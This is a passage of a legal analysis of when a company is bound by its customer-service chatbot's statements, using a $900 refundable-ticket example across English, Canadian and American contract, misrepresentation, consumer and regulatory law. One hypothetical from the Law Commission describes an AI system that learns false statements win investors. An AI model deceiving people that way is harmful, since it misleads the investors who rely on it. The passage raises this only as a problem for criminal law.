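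Parker-Grennan argued that the operator should have made players scroll through the rules before accepting them. Lady Justice Andrews rejected this because people would scroll to the bottom without reading. A link or drop-down menu can be enough if it gives customers an adequate opportunity to read the terms. But clicking "accept" does not always make the terms binding, for example if the website allows too little time to read them or spreads them over too many links.

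The operator would have had a weaker case if its system had been less consistent with its rules. Andrews said questions might arise about the operator's right to reject a win if the numbers had flashed and the final screen had confirmed the £1 million. An airline would have a similar problem if its chatbot promised a refund and its booking confirmation repeated the promise.

Canadian courts have extended the notice requirement to signed documents. In *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978), a customer paid extra for what he understood to be comprehensive cover for damage to a rental car. A clause in small, faint print on the back of the form removed the cover if he had drunk alcohol. He signed the form without reading it and crashed after drinking. The Ontario Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause because the company had reason to know that customers signed in a hurry without realising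 what the form contained, and it had not taken reasonable steps to point out the harsh terms.

*MacQuarie Equipment Finance Ltd. v. 2326695 Ontario Ltd. (Durham Drug Store)* (2020), decided by the Court of Appeal for Ontario, is even more useful to a chatbot's customer. A pharmacist had arranged for a firm to provide remote medical appointments at her shop. The firm sent her a draft agreement that she could end if the firm defaulted, and told her that a man would visit with the papers. He instead brought a lease for the equipment with a different company, and she could not cancel the lease for any reason. She was busy with customers and signed it, thinking it was a version of the agreement she had seen. When the medical service collapsed, the leasing company sued her for about C$90,000.

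The court accepted that no-cancellation clauses are common and not ordinarily harsh. This one had become harsh because it contradicted the only agreement the pharmacist had received, so the leasing company should have pointed it out. A "no refunds" clause is also common, but it is much more surprising to a customer if the seller's chatbot has just said the ticket is refundable. However, the court described the pharmacist's circumstances as highly unusual, and an airline would stress that she signed during a visit of a few minutes, whereas its customers can take their time reading a web page.

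In *Karroll v Silver Star* (1988), a British Columbia court put the point in terms of the objective test, saying that a party with reason to believe the signer is mistaken about a term cannot reasonably think the signer consented to it (quoted in Alexi's *What are the exceptions to a contract*). An airline has the whole chat on its servers. If a court decides that this record gave the airline reason to know what the customer believed, the click on "I agree" is poor evidence that the customer accepted a contradictory term.

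### Clauses that make the written terms the whole agreement

If an entire-agreement clause is part of the contract, it can defeat even a clear promise made earlier. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), Lord Sumption explained that these clauses stop a party from searching the negotiations for some chance remark on which to base a claim. English courts now routinely enforce them. Suppose a supplier's chatbot tells a café owner that a coffee machine comes with free servicing, and the owner then signs a contract that contains such a clause but does not mention servicing. The owner's contract claim for free servicing will probably fail.

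The clause does not usually affect a separate agreement for which the customer gave something separate in return. If the chatbot promised a free grinder to anyone who sent in an old machine, and the café owner sent one, the owner could still claim the grinder. A promise that a $900 ticket is refundable is harder to separate from the sale of the ticket, because it concerns what the $900 buys.

*Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951) helps customers against ordinary printed terms. A woman took a wedding dress to a cleaner's and asked why she had to sign a receipt. The assistant said it excluded liability for damage to beads and sequins, but the receipt excluded liability for all damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal did not let the company rely on the clause. Similarly, if an airline's chatbot wrongly says that a "no refunds" rule applies only to cancellations on the day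 of departure, the airline should not be able to use that rule against somebody who cancels a week earlier.

Under *Curtis*, the airline cannot rely on its clause, but a passenger who cancels a flight has no general right to a refund and still needs a promise of one. *J Evans v Merzario* (1976) is more helpful because the Court of Appeal enforced the promise itself. A freight company assured a customer that its containers would travel below deck, but one travelled on deck and fell into the sea. The court held the company to its assurance, although the company's printed conditions let it choose how to carry the goods.

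Lord Denning later cited *J Evans* for the view that an entire-agreement clause has no effect against an express promise that someone has relied on. Lord Sumption rejected this view in *Rock*, except perhaps where estoppel applies, and said that *J Evans* concerned a different kind of clause. *J Evans* therefore supports a customer whose ticket is subject to a printed "no refunds" rule, but it is much weaker authority if the contract also contains an entire-agreement clause.

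Even a valid entire-agreement clause does not normally prevent a claim for misrepresentation. Companies often add a clause in which the customer agrees that they have not relied on any earlier statement. Maitland Chambers' *First Tower Trustees Ltd v CDS (Superstores International) Ltd (2018)* describes a landlord that told a warehouse tenant it knew of no environmental problems, although it knew about asbestos. The Court of Appeal held that section 3 applied to the lease's non-reliance clause and that the landlord could not use the clause to escape liability.

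### Clauses that allow changes only in signed writing

The clause in dispute in *Rock* concerned promises made after the contract. It required changes to be in writing and signed for both sides. Rock Advertising rented an office in London and owed more than £12,000. Its director phoned the landlord's credit controller and, the trial judge found, agreed with her on a later payment schedule. Her boss rejected it.

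The judge found that the credit controller had apparent authority to agree to the new schedule, but the landlord still won because the Supreme Court held that parties can agree in advance that informal changes will be invalid. Lord Sumption noted that such clauses help companies control who can change a contract, a reason that applies equally to a chatbot.

A clause of this kind is no defence to the original $900 claim, because the chatbot gave its answer before the customer bought the ticket. The clause matters more if a chatbot tells an existing business customer that they can pay next month. The customer could reply that a chat, unlike a phone call, is already in writing, but would still have to show that both sides had signed it. In the Saskatchewan flax case, the majority accepted a thumbs-up as a signature on the facts of that case. So a company that doesn't want chats to count should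 exclude them expressly.

If the customer has acted on the new arrangement, estoppel may stop the company from relying on the clause. Sumption required at least words or conduct that clearly represented the change as valid despite its informality, and something more than the promise itself. So "You can pay next month" is not enough, but adding "and you don't need a signed amendment" comes closer, particularly if the customer then spends the money elsewhere.

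Canadian courts have been less willing to enforce these clauses. Sumption cited Ontario decisions that follow an older view, which the American judge Benjamin Cardozo put this way in 1919, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." On that view, people who informally agree to change a contract can also agree to drop the clause that forbids informal changes.

### Statutes that control the clauses

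The rulings in *Rock* and *First Tower* both concerned businesses, and consumers have more protection. Section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act has not applied to consumer contracts since 2015. They now come under Part 2 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which says a term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to the requirement of good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. The same test applies to notices about the parties' rights or the company's liability, so a company cannot avoid it by moving a clause from the terms into the chat window.

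The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that limit a trader's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents, or that make its commitments depend on a particular formality. Authority notices and written-changes clauses closely fit this description, and an entire-agreement clause can have much the same effect. The list is only a guide, so a court would also consider how clearly the company had explained the limit. The court would probably find it unfair for an airline to attract a customer with a promise in the chat and cancel that promise in terms it had not pointed out.

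Clever drafting is unlikely to get a company around the Misrepresentation Act. In *Cremdean*, Bridge imagined a clause under which the seller "shall be conclusively deemed to have made no representation", and doubted that a court would let it defeat the Act. A notice that nothing the chatbot writes counts as a statement by the company is open to the same doubt.

Narrower clauses are more likely to be upheld. In *Parker-Grennan*, Andrews mentioned a betting company's right to correct "any obvious errors" and cancel the affected bets, which another judge had upheld because the company had a legitimate interest in paying only for valid wins. An airline could use a similar clause to avoid selling a $900 seat for $9. The clause would not let it avoid an ordinary refund promise made in error, because the error would not be obvious to the customer.

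British Columbia's Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act voids most waivers of the rights it gives consumers. It also allows a court to hear evidence of what the parties understood about a consumer transaction, even if the contract excludes outside evidence. A shop in Vancouver therefore could not use an entire-agreement clause to keep a chat transcript out of court, though the customer would still have to persuade the judge that the transcript contained a promise.

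## Which other laws hold the company to the chatbot's words?

A customer who cannot prove a contractual promise may still have a claim because the chatbot's answer was false. For the $900 ticket, some of these claims would recover as much as a contract claim, and others much less. English law offers the most such claims because Parliament has added several to those that judges developed.

### Careless statements

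Until 1963, English courts rarely compensated people who lost money by believing a careless statement unless they had a contract with the speaker. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay for the advertising the agency was booking. The client's bank gave a favourable reference, the client collapsed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who answers a serious business enquiry can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on the answer. But the bank had given its reference "without responsibility", and UBC Wiki's *Torts/Negligence Misrepresentation* explains that this disclaimer defeated the claim. If an airline put the same words in its chat window, they would also have to pass the fairness test for consumer notices.

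The leading Canadian case is *Queen v Cognos* (1993). Douglas Queen, an accountant, left a secure job in Calgary to work on a software project in Ottawa. The manager who interviewed him did not mention that the company had yet to approve the project's funding. Queen lost the job about eighteen months later and won damages without having to prove that the manager was dishonest.

The tribunal in *Moffatt* took its requirements from *Cognos*. Under the first of them, the duty of care must rest on a "special relationship" between the two sides, according to a Manitoba judgment reproduced in Alexi's *What are the elements of a negligent misstatement claim?*

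An airline that invites customers to ask its chatbot about its fares can hardly deny the special relationship, but negligence is harder to prove. If a human clerk misreads the fare rules, the clerk has been careless, and the airline is liable for that carelessness even if it trained the clerk well. This vicarious liability does not apply to a chatbot, which is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. The customer therefore has to show that a human was careless, perhaps months before the conversation.

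### The Taskforce's legal statement

The most detailed English guidance on this problem is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published in July 2026. Six barristers drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in consultation with a wider group of experts. Whittaker, one of those experts, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The new statement may become similarly influential.

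The statement is about unintended harm. Morgan (2026) explains in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* that it leaves out how the law of contract formation applies to AI. Neither side can therefore cite the statement on whether a chatbot's answer was an offer or a term.

The taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf. This is a prediction because, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. The January draft mentioned *Moffatt* but, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, left open whether an English court would reach the same conclusion.

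Clear labelling can weaken the case against the business, but A&O Shearman add that a provider who labels the output as AI-generated may still make an implied representation about how it developed or tested the tool. If an airline labelled its chatbot "AI assistant, trained on our fare rules" but had never tested it on those rules, a customer could argue that the label was misleading, even if the label stopped a court from treating the refund answer as the airline's.

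The lawyers Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) go further in *New tech, old law part 2*, advising businesses to tell users that any views the chatbot expresses are not those of the organisation. That disclaimer makes sense for a chatbot that recommends films, but it is odd for one that explains the organisation's own rules.

On negligence, Slaughter and May report that the taskforce would focus on the careless acts that allowed the false answer, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment. A wrong answer is therefore not enough, and the claim fails if the airline did everything a careful company would do. To prove carelessness, the customer might show that the airline launched the chatbot without testing it on questions about refunds, or ignored earlier complaints about the same mistake.

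Most of the evidence is on the company's computers. Courts can respond by drawing inferences against a company that failed to keep relevant records, according to A&O Shearman's account of the statement. An airline that deleted its test results would then have trouble arguing that the customer had not proved that the testing was poor.

The customer's own behaviour also counts. The January draft listed factors that affect whether reliance was reasonable, including how the company marketed the tool and what society expects of language models. It added that the user's prompts may show what the user understood. A court can also reduce damages if the customer was partly at fault, though the final statement suggests this is less likely for a non-commercial user. If a court found the customer a quarter to blame for a $900 loss, it would award $675. English courts do not make this deduction when a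 company breaks a promise it had to keep however careful it was.

### Making the company prove what it believed

Under section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, which applies in England and Wales, the customer does not have to prove negligence. The customer must show that a false statement of fact by the other party to the contract led them to enter into it, and that they suffered a loss as a result. The company then has to pay unless it proves that it "had reasonable ground to believe and did believe" the statement until the contract was made. The customer can bring this claim only against the other party to the contract, so not against the developer of the language model.

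The defence is hard to prove even when a human made the statement. In *Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978), a manager told an excavation firm that two barges could each carry 1,600 tonnes, when the true figure was 1,055. He remembered the figure from Lloyd's Register, which was wrong. The Court of Appeal held the barge owners liable because he had also seen shipping documents with a more accurate figure, and the owners could not prove he had reasonable grounds for preferring the register. An airline whose own fare rules contradict its chatbot is in a similar position.

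The airline must also prove that it actually believed the statement, so its defence may fail before the question of reasonable grounds arises. Nobody at the airline believed that the $900 fare was refundable, because the employees who knew the rule believed the opposite and nobody else had considered the question. Read literally, section 2(1) therefore leaves a company with almost no defence when its chatbot invents a policy.

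A court might find this too harsh and accept a reasonable belief that the chatbot was generally accurate. But the Act requires belief in "the facts represented", which here means a belief about one fare, not general confidence in the chatbot. No English court appears to have decided the point. British Columbia's Business Practices and Consumer Protection Act also helps consumers with proof, by requiring a supplier accused of a deceptive practice to prove that it did not commit one.

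An honest statement of intention also gives no legal redress unless it is a contract term, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 5 in essence*. "This fare is refundable" describes an existing rule, so it can be a misrepresentation. "We'll give you your money back" is about the future, so the customer would have to argue that it implied something about the airline's present policy. A customer who fails to prove a contract because the chatbot's answer was too vague may have the same difficulty proving misrepresentation.

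Damages under section 2(1) follow the reliance measure. The Court of Appeal held in *Royscot Trust v Rogerson* (1991) that they can include losses nobody could have foreseen, because the Act makes the company liable as if it had been fraudulent.

Many consumers cannot claim these damages, because section 2(4) excludes them if the consumer has a right to redress for the same statement under the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008. As Poole, Devenney and Shaw-Mellors explain in *Chapter 9 key facts checklists*, those regulations let a consumer who was misled unwind the contract, claim a discount or seek damages. A company can defend the claim for damages by proving that the error was an accident and that it took all reasonable precautions, but this defence does not stop the consumer from unwinding the contract or claiming a discount.

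The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for a successor to this scheme by allowing ministers to make regulations setting out consumers' rights of redress for unfair commercial practices. Which rules apply may therefore depend on when the chatbot gave its answer. Section 2(1) remains most useful to business customers, such as a café owner whose supplier's chatbot misdescribed a coffee machine.

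### Undoing the purchase

A customer who enters into a contract because of a false statement can often rescind the contract, which means both sides return what they received. The customer does not have to prove negligence. Under section 1 of the Misrepresentation Act, rescission remains possible even if the statement became a term of the contract or the parties have already performed the contract.

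Rescission is especially useful in a refund dispute. If the chatbot's false answer persuaded the customer to buy the $900 ticket, rescission returns the ticket to the airline and the $900 to the customer. The customer gets the refund the chatbot described without having to prove a promise.

The customer must still act in time. Someone who discovers that the fare is non-refundable and decides to keep the ticket normally cannot rescind later. Rescission would not have helped Moffatt, because he had already taken the flight and had nothing to give back. A court also has discretion under section 2(2) to uphold the contract and award damages instead, unless section 2(4) excludes them.

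### Can a company lie if nobody knew?

Deceit is the tort of making a false statement that somebody is meant to act on. The speaker must know the statement is false or not care whether it is true. This requirement is a serious obstacle to a customer's claim when a language model wrote the statement and no human read it.

The Court of Appeal considered a similar situation in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), where one person knew the facts and another made the statement. The owner of a bungalow knew that it had needed repeated repairs for subsidence. His estate agent, who did not know this, told the buyers that a building society would readily lend on it. The owner neither authorised the statement nor knew about it. The buyers' claim for deceit failed because neither man had been dishonest, and the court would not combine the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement. Likewise, an employee who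 knows the refund rules is not dishonest merely because the company's chatbot contradicts them.

But an employee does not have to read every message for the company to be liable. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce requires enough human involvement in the "parameters, objectives or deployment" of the chatbot's communications. Suppose a manager reads transcripts on Monday and learns that the chatbot is describing non-refundable fares as refundable. Ticket sales are up, so the manager leaves it running. A customer who gets the same answer on Tuesday has a good argument that the manager knew the answer would be false and meant customers to act on it. A company that told its chatbot to say whatever would close the sale could be liable on the ground that it did not care whether the chatbot's statements were true.

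For most customers, a claim in deceit adds legal costs and recovers little extra money, because a court requires strong evidence before it finds anyone dishonest. The claim is mainly useful when a company has let its chatbot keep repeating an error that makes the company money.

### When a statute turns information into a term

Section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* comes much closer to giving the customer a contractual promise. It applies to contracts in which a business supplies a service to a consumer. Anything the business says or writes to the consumer about itself or the service becomes a term if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to make the contract. This applies even if the statement would not count as a promise under the ordinary rules.

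The government's explanatory notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* explain that the Act covers traders' statements because, although a statement might already be a term under the general law, a trader could try to argue that it was not bound. In the notes' example, a trader who says he will install wooden windows and fully finish the frames breaks the contract if he applies only primer and tells the customer to do the painting. The Act also covers information about the trader itself, such as a commitment to pay its workers the minimum wage.

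Section 50 also covers information that the consumer takes into account when making a decision about the service *after* entering into the contract. This could help a passenger who cancels because the chatbot said, after they had paid, that the ticket was refundable. At common law, the passenger must show fresh consideration for the airline's promise, but under section 50 it should be enough that they relied on the answer in deciding to cancel.

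The business can qualify its statement, but only on the same occasion. "This fare is refundable, but only as a voucher" gives the customer a right to a voucher. An email the next day would be too late unless the customer expressly agreed to the change. The hardest cases involve a general warning in the chat window or a contradictory rule on the payment page a few minutes later. The explanatory notes refer to information that the trader "clearly qualified" when giving it. A notice beside the "buy" button that the ticket is non-refundable might meet that standard if the chat and purchase formed one transaction, but "AI can make mistakes" does not state the actual refund rule.

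Under section 57, a business cannot use its written terms to exclude its liability under section 50. This rule also covers clauses that would prevent the obligation from arising, so an entire-agreement clause should not defeat a consumer's claim.

If the business breaks a term that section 50 has added, the consumer can claim a price reduction of up to the full price. If the term concerns how the business performs the service, the consumer may first have to let the business redo it, unless that is impossible. The consumer can also claim damages, but not twice for the same loss. For the $900 ticket, either a full price reduction or damages for the broken refund term would come to $900.

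### Does section 50 apply to flights?

The services chapter has applied to consumer transport since 1 October 2016, under *The Consumer Rights Act 2015 (Commencement No. 3) Order 2015* as later amended. The government had considered exempting airlines from the ban on limiting refunds to less than the ticket price. After a consultation, the Department for Transport decided to apply the Act in full to aviation, largely because consumer groups argued that passengers should have the same rights as other customers.

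However, the department concluded that the scope for additional claims against airlines would be limited. International conventions govern most air routes, and the department says they remain the exclusive basis of claim where they apply. Section 53 of the Act preserves that exclusivity by making the services chapter subject to other legislation that restricts rights connected with a service.

A passenger with a refund dispute can reasonably reply that the conventions do not cover it. They deal with matters such as injury, lost baggage and delay, and an airline that refuses a refund after a passenger cancels has not injured or delayed anybody. The department's statement does not settle that argument, and an airline would probably raise the point.

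### *Moffatt* under section 50

Suppose Moffatt had booked a flight within Britain with a British airline whose chatbot had given the same answer about bereavement fares. The answer was in writing and concerned the price of the service, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt relied on it when buying the tickets. Leaving the conventions aside, if a court attributed the chatbot's words to the airline, the right to apply after travelling would be a term of the contract.

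The airline's best defence would be that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, which qualified the answer on the same occasion. Moffatt could reply that the linked page contradicted the answer, and that the link text, "bereavement fares", did not indicate this. A trader who states one rule and links to the opposite one has not clearly qualified the first, so Moffatt should win.

Under section 50, Moffatt would therefore not have to prove negligence, or that a reasonable person would have understood the answer as a promise, which is the most uncertain part of the contract claim. The objective test would still matter, because a court has to decide what the chatbot's words meant, and the natural way is to ask how a reasonable customer would have read them. Otherwise a joke about giving a passenger the airline could become a term because the passenger claimed to have taken it into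 account.

The section also does not address customers who knew the answer was wrong. A court could hold that such a customer had not taken the answer into account as information, or it could apply the ordinary rules on mistake.

A Canadian copy of section 50 might not have helped Moffatt. If it contained the same exception for other legislation, Air Canada could still have relied on the statutory rule that an airline may charge only the fares in its published tariff.

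### Estoppel

In England and Canada, promissory estoppel may extend a return period, but it does not usually create a new right to a refund. American courts are more generous. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a court can enforce a promise without consideration if the speaker should reasonably have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. A company that installs a chatbot to answer customers' questions should expect them to rely on ordinary answers. The court can limit the remedy, so the customer might recover only what they lost by relying on the promise.

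### Regulators

Few customers will sue over a $40 refund, even if a chatbot has misled thousands of them. A regulator can deal with all their cases together.

In Britain, the CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 tells businesses to respond accurately to questions about prices, products and rights. When an AI agent handles refunds, somebody with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps overlooking an extended returns period, for example, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflow. The guidance also advises businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions.

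This advice could help a customer who sues in negligence. It does not set the legal standard of care, but a company that never looked at its chatbot's conversations would have to explain why it ignored the regulator's advice.

Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it without first going to court. Beale & Co list the rules on unfair commercial practices and parts of the Consumer Rights Act among the laws it can enforce this way. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of the business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to SMB's *Consumer Law Elements of DMCC*. A shop with a turnover of £1 million could face a fine of up to £300,000, and an airline with a turnover of £5 billion could face one of up to £500 million. A company that quickly corrected an isolated mistake would have good reason to expect a far smaller fine.

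A German court has treated a chatbot's false claims as a misleading commercial practice. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court ordered a company run by two doctors to stop the claims and held the doctors responsible for what the chatbot said, whatever data it had used. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

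DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills proposed in several states that would make companies liable for financial losses caused by materially misleading information from their customer-service bots. The bills reject the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity. They would let customers sue over the misleading information itself, so a court would not need to find a promise.

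### The routes compared

| Route | What must be proved | Does fault matter? | What the customer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual promise | The company appeared to promise, and the customer believed it and contracted on that basis | No | The value of the promise ($900 for the ticket) |
| Section 50 (UK consumer services) | The business made a statement about itself or the service, and the consumer took it into account | No | A price reduction, up to the full price, or damages |
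| Negligent misstatement | A special relationship, a false statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | Yes, and the customer must prove it | The loss caused by relying on the statement |
| Section 2(1) (England and Wales) | The other party made a false statement of fact that led to the contract and caused loss | Yes, but the company must prove its reasonable belief | The loss caused by relying on the statement, unless consumer redress replaces this claim |
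| Rescission | A false statement of fact led to the contract | No | The price, in exchange for returning what the customer bought |
| UK consumer redress | A misleading practice influenced the consumer's decision | Only as a defence to damages | A refund, a discount or damages, depending on the rules in force |
| Deceit | Somebody at the company knew the statement was false or did not care, and meant customers to act on it | Yes, dishonesty | All loss flowing directly from the lie |
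| Promissory estoppel | A clear promise, reliance, and unfairness in going back on it | No | Protection from the company's strict rights, and in the United States sometimes money |
| CMA enforcement | The regulator must prove a breach of consumer law | No intention to mislead is needed | Possibly compensation, while any fine goes to the state |

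## Does the test still make sense when no mind stands behind the words?

Under the objective test, a court looks at what the company appeared to intend. A booking clerk who writes "You'll get your money back" normally means something by it, but a language model may mean nothing by the same sentence, and nobody at the airline has considered whether the customer should get a refund. Whether this defeats the customer's contractual claim depends on why courts go by appearances.

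### Why contract law is objective

The usual reason for the objective test is to protect people who rely on what others tell them. A customer who reads that a $900 fare is refundable may pass up a refundable ticket elsewhere. If the airline could avoid the promise by proving it privately meant something else, the customer would lose money because of an intention they couldn't have known about. Allen and Widdison (1996) quote the English scholar Patrick Atiyah in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* He argued that a person who signs a contract is liable because of "what he does rather than what he intends", since others are likely to rely on it.

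Judging contracts by appearances also makes them more certain. A judge can read an email but can only guess what its writer was thinking. A bank that relies on a company's contracts when it lends money can read those contracts, but it cannot question everyone who negotiated them.

Another reason is that speakers choose their words and can usually prevent a misunderstanding more easily than listeners can, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the impression they create.

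None of these reasons requires a human to have written the sentence. The customer who gave up another ticket has lost the same amount whoever wrote the answer. Certainty may be easier with a chatbot, because there is no private thought for the two sides to argue about. Responsibility requires a person who could have acted differently, but that person can be the manager who put the chatbot on the website.

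A promise that nobody thought of is harder to explain if contracts are based on consent. Many lawyers think people owe contractual duties because they have consented to them, and that appearances matter mainly as evidence of consent. Radin (2000) pointed out that electronic contracts do not look like the traditional "meeting of the minds", because a person deals with a computer interface instead of another person.

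### The objection that nobody intended anything

The objection is that something can appear to agree only if it is capable of agreeing. If a parrot in a travel agency says "full refund", no sensible customer thinks they have been promised one. A customer whose chat window is labelled "AI assistant" likewise knows that no employee has considered their refund. The objection therefore relies on the customer's own viewpoint, which the test normally protects.

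Allen and Widdison illustrated the problem with an imaginary seller of widgets. The seller's computer quotes a price using a formula it developed itself, accepts a buyer's order and sends the goods. The seller never learns of the sale, so it is hard to say whose intention made the contract. The computer's intention cannot count, because a computer cannot be a party, and the seller had no intention about this sale. A court could say that the program embodied the seller's intention, but the program had worked out the formula on its own.

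Some practising lawyers took the objection seriously. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) noted that trading programs usually deal with each other under the rules of an exchange, which make their contracts enforceable. The firm thought that where no such rules apply, "technically, such interaction cannot create a contract" in English law. Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) reached a similar conclusion about American law. She saw only a tenuous case under existing doctrine for enforcing terms negotiated by a "black box" program, whose logic people cannot follow, as distinct from a "clear box" one.

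### The company's decision to let the chatbot answer

The best reply to this objection is that customers believe the airline is agreeing to something, whether or not they think the chatbot is, because the airline put the chatbot on its support page and invited them to ask it about fares. A company has no mind of its own either. Someone who reads a price on its website takes it to be the company's price without imagining a particular employee thinking about them.

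Allen and Widdison offered two ways to put this reply into legal form. One compares the company to a person who signs a contract without reading it, and who is bound by terms they never thought about because they chose to sign. The other treats the company as making a standing promise, such as "If you order goods from my computer, I promise to supply those goods." The buyer accepts by placing an order, as in *Carlill*.

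They saw a weakness in the comparison with an unread contract. Someone who signs a contract without reading it still knows they are making one, but the owner of a trading computer may not know that a particular sale has happened. This matters less in the $900 example, since the airline means to sell tickets and only the refund term comes from the chatbot.

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, accepted a similar argument two months after Clifford Chance published its warning. It was advising the government on smart legal contracts, which a computer program carries out at least partly by itself. *Smart contracts* reports the Commission's conclusion that existing law can clearly support them. The Commission's announcement in PoliticsHome, *The law of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts*, adds that in some contexts judges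 need only develop the common law step by step. According to Allen & Overy, the Commission relied on *Thornton*, *Software Solutions Partners* and *Quoine* on how contracts are formed.

In *Smart Contracts*, the barrister Jack Castle (2022) applied this to a program that offers digital tokens on a public blockchain, a shared record that anyone can use. He wrote that placing the program there will probably show an objective intention to make an offer to everyone with access. The decision to publish the program is the act that counts. But such a program follows code that its owner could have read beforehand, and the advice appeared a year before ChatGPT. It is good support for treating deployment as an act of agreement, but weaker support for holding a company to a sentence that nobody could have read in advance.

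A company can still question what its decision to deploy a chatbot conveyed, since it never announced that it would honour whatever the program wrote. Allen and Widdison worried that treating a computer as a mere tool would bind traders to any output it could theoretically produce. They imagined a vending machine that drops two drinks for the price of one, where the buyer cannot claim that the seller has decided to give drinks away.

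A court can decide that example without a special rule for computers. It can treat the machine as the seller's and still find that no reasonable buyer would see the second drink as part of the deal. By the same reasoning, a support chatbot's offer to sell an aircraft would not bind the company. This supports Shawn Bayern's complaint that agency law needlessly complicates cases involving unexpected outputs.

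### When the company took reasonable care

Suppose an airline tests its chatbot on 10,000 refund questions, corrects every mistake it finds and checks a sample of conversations each day, but the chatbot still offers a customer a refund that doesn't exist. The airline can fairly say it did everything a responsible company would do.

In negligence, that may be a complete defence. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures a child for reasons nobody can discover. The injury may be foreseeable, because even a very small risk can be. But if the companies behind the robot took all reasonable precautions, they have not breached their duty of care, and the family may have nobody to sue. The Commission calls this a liability gap.

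It describes a similar difficulty in criminal law. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and no human reads them. The system learns that false statements persuade more investors to sign. Prosecutors might be unable to prove that the company knew of the false statements or recklessly ignored the risk.

Contract law largely avoids these gaps, because Blackburn's test applies whether or not the company was careless or knew what it was saying. A careful airline might cite Hannen's version of the test, in which a party loses the right to rely on his real meaning by his own *fault*. But the customer needs protection however well the airline tested its software.

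The airline can also spread the cost. Suppose that one in every 1,000 conversations leads to an invented $900 refund that the airline has to pay. Over 100,000 conversations it would pay $90,000, or 90 cents for each. A single customer who loses $900 has nobody to share it with. (A small shop with few conversations cannot spread the loss so easily, although it may be able to insure against it.)

### When one error reaches thousands of customers

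A clerk who misunderstands the refund rules may mislead a few dozen people before a colleague notices. If a chatbot retrieves the wrong document, it can give 10,000 customers the same wrong answer in a weekend. If 1,000 of them later cancel $900 tickets, the airline owes $900,000.

Scholz begins her article with an example of automated contracting from 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by 9% while programs bought and sold in milliseconds. She warns that such failures may be harder to reverse in other industries.

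The airline's best argument is that the liability is out of proportion to the mistake. Many of the 1,000 customers would have bought the same ticket anyway, so they lost nothing by believing the chatbot. Yet each can claim the full $900. A small company might go bankrupt because of one misfiled document.

But the objective test applies to each customer separately, and none of them has a weaker claim because the chatbot misled other people too. The airline was also paid for 10,000 tickets, some of which it sold because of the answer. Only the airline can see all the conversations, so it can search them for the error and email customers who have not yet bought. Once those customers know the truth, they can no longer rely on the promise.

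When an error has spread widely, the size of the bill is therefore a reason to consider limiting damages, perhaps by statute, but a poor reason to say that the company made no promise. Some businesses accept the loss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company whose owner used AI for customer service and honoured the wrong prices it quoted, while testing the software to prevent more errors. He may have done so to protect his reputation, so the example doesn't show whether the law required it.

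### When the same question gets different answers

Suppose a chatbot tells one customer that a fare is refundable and, the same afternoon, tells another that the same fare is not. The airline cannot have intended both answers, so it is difficult to say that the program reflects the airline's intention. The majority in *Quoine* could examine the programmer's plans because that software was deterministic, but a chatbot's two answers have no comparable plan behind them.

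If the relevant act is the airline's decision to let the chatbot answer, the chatbot's inconsistent answers are easier to explain. Each customer has a separate conversation and makes a separate contract, as if they had spoken to different clerks. A customer who was told "yes" may therefore have a refund term that a customer who was told "no" does not. This is unfair in a sense, but customers often buy the same kind of seat on different terms.

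The position changes when one customer receives both answers. Suppose the chatbot wrongly says "yes" 5% of the time, independently each time it is asked. A customer who asks 14 times has about a 51% chance of getting at least one "yes". Someone who has read 13 refusals can hardly believe that a "yes" on the fourteenth try is the airline's policy. If the chatbot gives one "yes" and one "no", a reasonable customer should ask a human or read the fare rules before paying.

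### Four alternatives

Several scholars propose changing the law. The table applies their proposals to a case in which a chatbot wrongly promises an honest customer a refund on a $900 ticket.

| Proposal | Who would owe the customer money? | What would the dispute be about? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat software as an agent | The company | Whether the answer was within the software's authority |
| Give software limited legal personality | The software, and the company only if the law also made it liable | Whether the software has any money |
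| Enforce only foreseeable output | The company, if it could have foreseen the answer | What the company could have predicted |
| Leave misstatements to tort and consumer law | The company, sometimes for less than $900 | Fault, loss or the wording of a statute |

### Treating software as an agent

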